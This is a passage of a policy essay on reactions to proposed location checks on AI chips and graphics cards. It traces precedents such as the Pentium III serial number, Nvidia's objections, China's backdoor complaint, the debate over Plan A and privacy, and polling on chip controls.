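Most critics wanted Intel to go further. David Banisar, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, pointed out that websites could still refuse to serve anyone who withheld the number. According to IT World Canada, the groups also worried that other software could secretly turn the feature back on, and they asked the Federal Trade Commission to force a recall. The ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999) includes a letter to Intel's chief executive objecting to the number "whether the default is on or off".

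Intel's processor serial number was a poor way to identify users because, as IT World Canada noted, it identified a processor, and people often share computers or use several. Intel later decided to leave it out of its next processor design. An unnamed Intel source said the security gains were too small to outweigh "the bad rep it would give us".

The Pentium III is a useful precedent for a location check because both rely on a permanent identity inside the chip. A location check also reveals the chip's approximate location, and it sends the answer to a chipmaker or government instead of a shop. Intel could back down quickly because it had chosen the feature itself, but a chipmaker obeying a law would have to keep the check until Congress or BIS changed the rule.

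Intel's retreat does not show how many buyers cared about the serial number. The boycott had run for only a few hours, too short a time to affect sales, and Intel may have feared bad publicity more than lost customers. People do not always reject identifiers, since billions later bought smartphones with advertising identifiers that apps could read. But a phone gives its owner a lot in return. The Pentium III's number mainly helped websites, and a location check on a gaming card would give the card's owner almost nothing.

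### Nvidia's complaint about gaming PCs

When the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Nvidia argued that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the new limits excluded gaming chips, according to Bloomberg's *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips*.

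Raimondo described what gamers would have experienced more accurately. The RTX 5090 was fast enough to fall under the rule's worldwide license requirement, but the exceptions would have let shops in most countries keep selling it. Nvidia's sentence is defensible mainly because it refers to "technology" rather than products, and a data center chip can share a design with a gaming card, as the L4 does with the RTX 4070.

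Nvidia's main concern was data center sales, not gamers. The rule would have capped sales of data center chips to most countries, and data centers bring in about nine tenths of the company's revenue. The other critics Bloomberg quoted did not mention gaming. Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell warned that foreign buyers would turn to Huawei, and European officials wanted to keep buying American AI chips without limits. The complaint is therefore better evidence of which arguments Nvidia thought would persuade people than of what PC owners wanted.

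### The gaming press and the May 2025 bill

The Chip Security Act gave gaming sites a more concrete story four months later. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. inks bill to force geo-tracking tech* said the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 would probably need tracking features, a fair reading of the text at that stage. PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs* took a mocking tone, accepting the case for protecting America's lead in AI but calling the idea of its writer's graphics card as a national security threat "a little silly". TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* covered the same bill without mentioning gamers.

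TechRadar quoted a detail that Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer did not spell out, which is that the requirement applied to products before they were exported, or moved or transferred abroad. A card bought and kept at home in the United States would have been unaffected, so the people with reason to worry were those in other countries.

In the forum thread *U.S. inks bill to force geo-tracking tech for GPUs and servers*, the first commenter asked how tracking would fit with European privacy law. Another said that police where they live needed a warrant to track a phone, and that they did not want a foreign government following their movements. The same commenter asked whether the bill would cover laptops. It would not have, because even the laptop version of the RTX 5090 falls below the export threshold.

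The thread has only about 20 posts, with roughly as much discussion of whether tracking would work as of privacy. One reader pointed out that Chinese workshops already moved graphics chips to new circuit boards, so a tracking device on the original board would be useless. Another suggested that China could rent data centers abroad, a gap that BIS tried to close 18 months later. Others expected a remote off switch to follow and joked about police arresting children who took a gaming PC to China on vacation. One defender replied that the government would be tracking products, not people.

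Twenty posts on a hardware site are useful for the objections they raise, several of which were sound, but they are not reliable evidence of what the general public, or even gamers, think. Lawmakers narrowed the bill within about two months, but that is weak evidence that gamers influenced them, since chipmakers also opposed the bill and had much more influence in Washington.

### China's complaint and Nvidia's answer

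The most serious foreign reaction to the tracking bill came from China's government. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, the data center chip Nvidia had designed for China, Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The regulator cited American lawmakers' call for tracking features and unnamed American experts who supposedly said Nvidia could already locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control.

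A summons is usually not a penalty under Chinese law, and the possible fines were trivial for Nvidia, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Losing customers would have cost far more. After the American memory maker Micron failed a Chinese security review in 2023, operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them.

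China had an interest in promoting its own chips, so its complaint is weak evidence that the H20 was unsafe. But the Chip Security Act had not advanced since its introduction when China complained, so the proposal alone was enough to create trouble for an American company abroad. Foreign buyers of gaming cards could have similar doubts, with no way to check whether an American chip contained a hidden control.

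Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia responded within days, in English and Chinese. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It lists game consoles among the products that contain Nvidia GPUs, along with medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

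The statement's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The government could recover the keys to the communications the chip encrypted. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its backdoor undermined people's trust. The chip is a good comparison for a kill switch, since both give an outsider power over someone else's device. The Pentium III's serial number is a closer match for a location check, and people objected to it more over privacy than hacking.

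Nvidia's own standard for such software was user consent. It accepted features such as a phone's "find my phone" because they are optional and under the user's control. That position has since become harder to reconcile with its practice, because in November 2026 it moved to require foreign cloud companies to run its location software. Those companies can still refuse and buy elsewhere, at least in theory. A gamer whose card would not work without reporting to its maker would have less choice than Nvidia's standard calls for.

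Supporters of the Chip Security Act answered that Nvidia was attacking something the bill did not contain. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, describes the bill as explicitly forbidding kill switches, but the wording it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them. The Commerce Department could still propose a kill switch under its other powers, so a clause prohibiting them would give worried owners more protection.

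### Would Plan A create a surveillance state?

The argument moved from particular chips to personal computing in general in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published Plan A. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed the ten most common criticisms of the plan, including the claim that controls on computing power amount to an authoritarian dystopia. The list reflects his impression of online debate, mostly among people who already follow AI closely.

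Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, replied on Astral Codex Ten that its rules would fall on chip factories, large buyers and data centers. He compared them to American rules on drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and accept inspections. He said those rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages, but hardly anyone calls them a police state. He expected chips to be easier to regulate because they are made in fewer factories, owned by larger companies.

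Alexander's comparison with controlled drugs is less reassuring for consumers than he intended. As he mentions, pharmacies must also record each sale of a controlled drug in a database that doctors across the state can search. The equivalent for graphics cards would be a register of buyers. Plan A does not propose one for consumer hardware, but the drug rules show that a system that starts with factories can end up recording individual customers.

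Alexander also noted that an H100 costs about $40,000, so anyone whose computer cost less can be fairly sure it does not contain that kind of chip. This test works for almost every new laptop and phone, but it fails for people who buy old data center hardware that companies have discarded. One reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, described doing that for a cheap home machine in 2016. The reader did not expect to lose a laptop but worried about having to register a home server.

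The same reader would accept limits only on hardware too powerful to run from an ordinary 120-volt outlet, provided the threshold moved as technology improved. This is more practical than it sounds. A standard American household circuit can supply about 1,440 watts continuously, enough for a PC with two RTX 5090s, while the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow 37 such cards. An exemption based on electricity would automatically allow more computing power as chips became more efficient, which would please hobbyists and worry anyone trying to hold AI below a fixed level of ability.

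Critics have a better case against Plan A's later measures. Alexander concedes that if production grew quickly, governments might have to tax consumer hardware until makers could design chips that could not train AI. Owners would pay the tax but would not need a license. Some readers feared the redesign more than the tax, because they did not want a manufacturer deciding what their computers could do. One had chosen AMD cards partly because of Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining.

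How much controls would restrict owners depends on the method. Selling cards with fewer AI circuits would not require monitoring their owners, but a software limit would have to inspect what the card was doing, which is close to the locked-down PC that critics fear.

Another reader predicted that regulators would set a threshold, chipmakers would design just below it, and regulators would widen the rule until it covered nearly every computer. Nvidia has already designed data center chips for China to fall just below the thresholds, and one of BIS's responses also brought the RTX 4090 under control. But BIS has kept the exemption for most consumer chips throughout, and in the 1990s the government repeatedly loosened its limits on ordinary computers. The controls could still expand as the reader predicted, but the record so far does not show them moving toward the average PC.

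Readers disagreed about how much this mattered. One found that renting out an RTX 4070 for AI training would earn only a few dollars a month after electricity costs. Another asked why anyone should care what a few hobbyists hated, given the danger that Plan A is meant to prevent. The hobbyists' defenders replied that hobbyists vote. One reader estimated that a related forum had about 250 posts on whether people could still build gaming PCs, and only one pointing out that the proposed rules would not apply to consumer graphics cards. The estimate may be rough, but it suggests that alarm about a plan's later stages spreads more widely than reassurance about its first stage.

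### Monitoring chips or monitoring what people do

David S. J., who says he played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip export controls, made a more technical argument before Plan A came out. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, he rejects the common comparison between AI chips and uranium. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can make sure that a power plant uses its fuel for electricity without monitoring the people who use that electricity.

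The same AI chips can do dangerous and harmless work, so an inspector has to learn something about the computation itself to tell the two apart. David S. J. spent months looking for a method that could identify only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. He therefore believes governments could not control chips as tightly as some people propose without intruding heavily on everybody's life. He still supports some export controls and know-your-customer rules for sellers.

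His argument is strongest against monitoring what chips compute. It is weaker against a limit on how many chips one person can own, because counting cards does not reveal what they are doing. The draft treaty sets such a limit, which would leave alone anyone with a few gaming cards. But the problem would return if inspectors had to search private buildings for 38 cards hidden among ordinary PCs. His objection is therefore more serious when the limit is lower, and least serious for rules that cover only large data centers.

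The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn sees the main threat to privacy in data centers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI, because optical taps would let them read the data passing through data centers. The plan guarantees that some services will not keep users' data. By 1a3orn's account, this guarantee covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents, while the plan allows up to 100 billion without it, a million times as many.

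Alexander had written that nobody would search home PCs for forbidden models, because companies would stop training new ones that people could download. 1a3orn sees that as part of the problem, because without new models to run at home, people would have to send their questions to data centers that governments can monitor. Gaming PCs would remain legal but would gradually stop being a private alternative.

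In a reply, Kokotajlo and colleagues' side conceded some ground, arguing that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on new downloadable models and with a much larger private share of computing. They also claimed that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would control the best AI. The first point is useful because it separates the plan's aim from its least popular parts, though keeping downloadable models would leave the risk that people misuse them at home. The second depends on forecasts that nobody can test yet.

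### What the polls asked

The only poll found with a direct question about chip checks is the AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for stronger AI policy, told 1,023 likely voters that the Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced AI chips "add checks" and report signs of diversion to banned countries or users. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to end sales of advanced AI chips to China, asked 1,000 registered voters about those sales in a YouGov poll.

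General polls about AI are a separate kind of evidence. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security, and AP-NORC, in a poll published in October 2026, asked about the pace of AI development.

| Poll | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Checks on exported AI chips | 60% support, 15% oppose, 24% not sure |
| American Compass | Selling AI chips to China | 58% would ban all sales, 33% would allow only less advanced chips, 9% would allow the most advanced |
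| Gallup | Rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% for keeping the rules, 9% for developing AI as fast as possible, 11% not sure |
| AP-NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

The Chip Security Act had majority support among Republicans (68%), Democrats (57%) and independents (54%). Part of that support probably comes from the question's wording, since few people would oppose stopping shipments to "banned countries or users" and the question mentions neither location tracking nor any cost. Among the same respondents, 63% supported a bill on chipmaking equipment and 66% supported one on congressional oversight of exports. These similar figures suggest that people were reacting mainly to the idea of keeping technology from adversaries rather than to each bill's details.

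American Compass worded its poll more carefully, giving respondents arguments on both sides before they answered, but its question was about sales to another country. Support for a total ban was lower among people born from 1997 onward, at 39%, but only 122 of them took part, so that figure could easily be off by nine points.

American voters are also the wrong group to ask about consent to the current bill, and none of these polls surveyed the people it would burden. The June 2026 version does not require any checks on chips in the United States. It would burden data centers in places such as Malaysia and, if Congress dropped the exemption for gaming cards, gamers in cities such as Munich or São Paulo.

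General polls on AI can be read as showing either support for or opposition to controls on personal hardware. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might welcome limits on powerful home computers, or might distrust the companies and officials in charge of those limits. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that, among 13 areas of life, Americans were most pessimistic about AI's effect on personal privacy and data security, where expectations of harm exceeded expectations of benefit by 63 points. A rule that collected the locations of people's computers for the sake of AI safety would raise that concern.

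Annenberg also found that opposition to building a data center nearby had risen 12 points since March 2026, while views on regulating AI had barely changed. People's general views on AI policy therefore do not predict how they will react to something in their own neighborhood, and a control on the family computer would affect them even more directly.

*What does the public think about AI*, a research review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cautions that wording affects the results of AI surveys, and it would matter a great deal in any new poll on chip controls. A pollster could ask half of a sample whether AI chips in foreign data centers should have to report their location, and the other half whether graphics cards in home computers should. The difference between the two answers would show how much of the 60% support depends on people assuming that the rule would apply only to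 other people's hardware.
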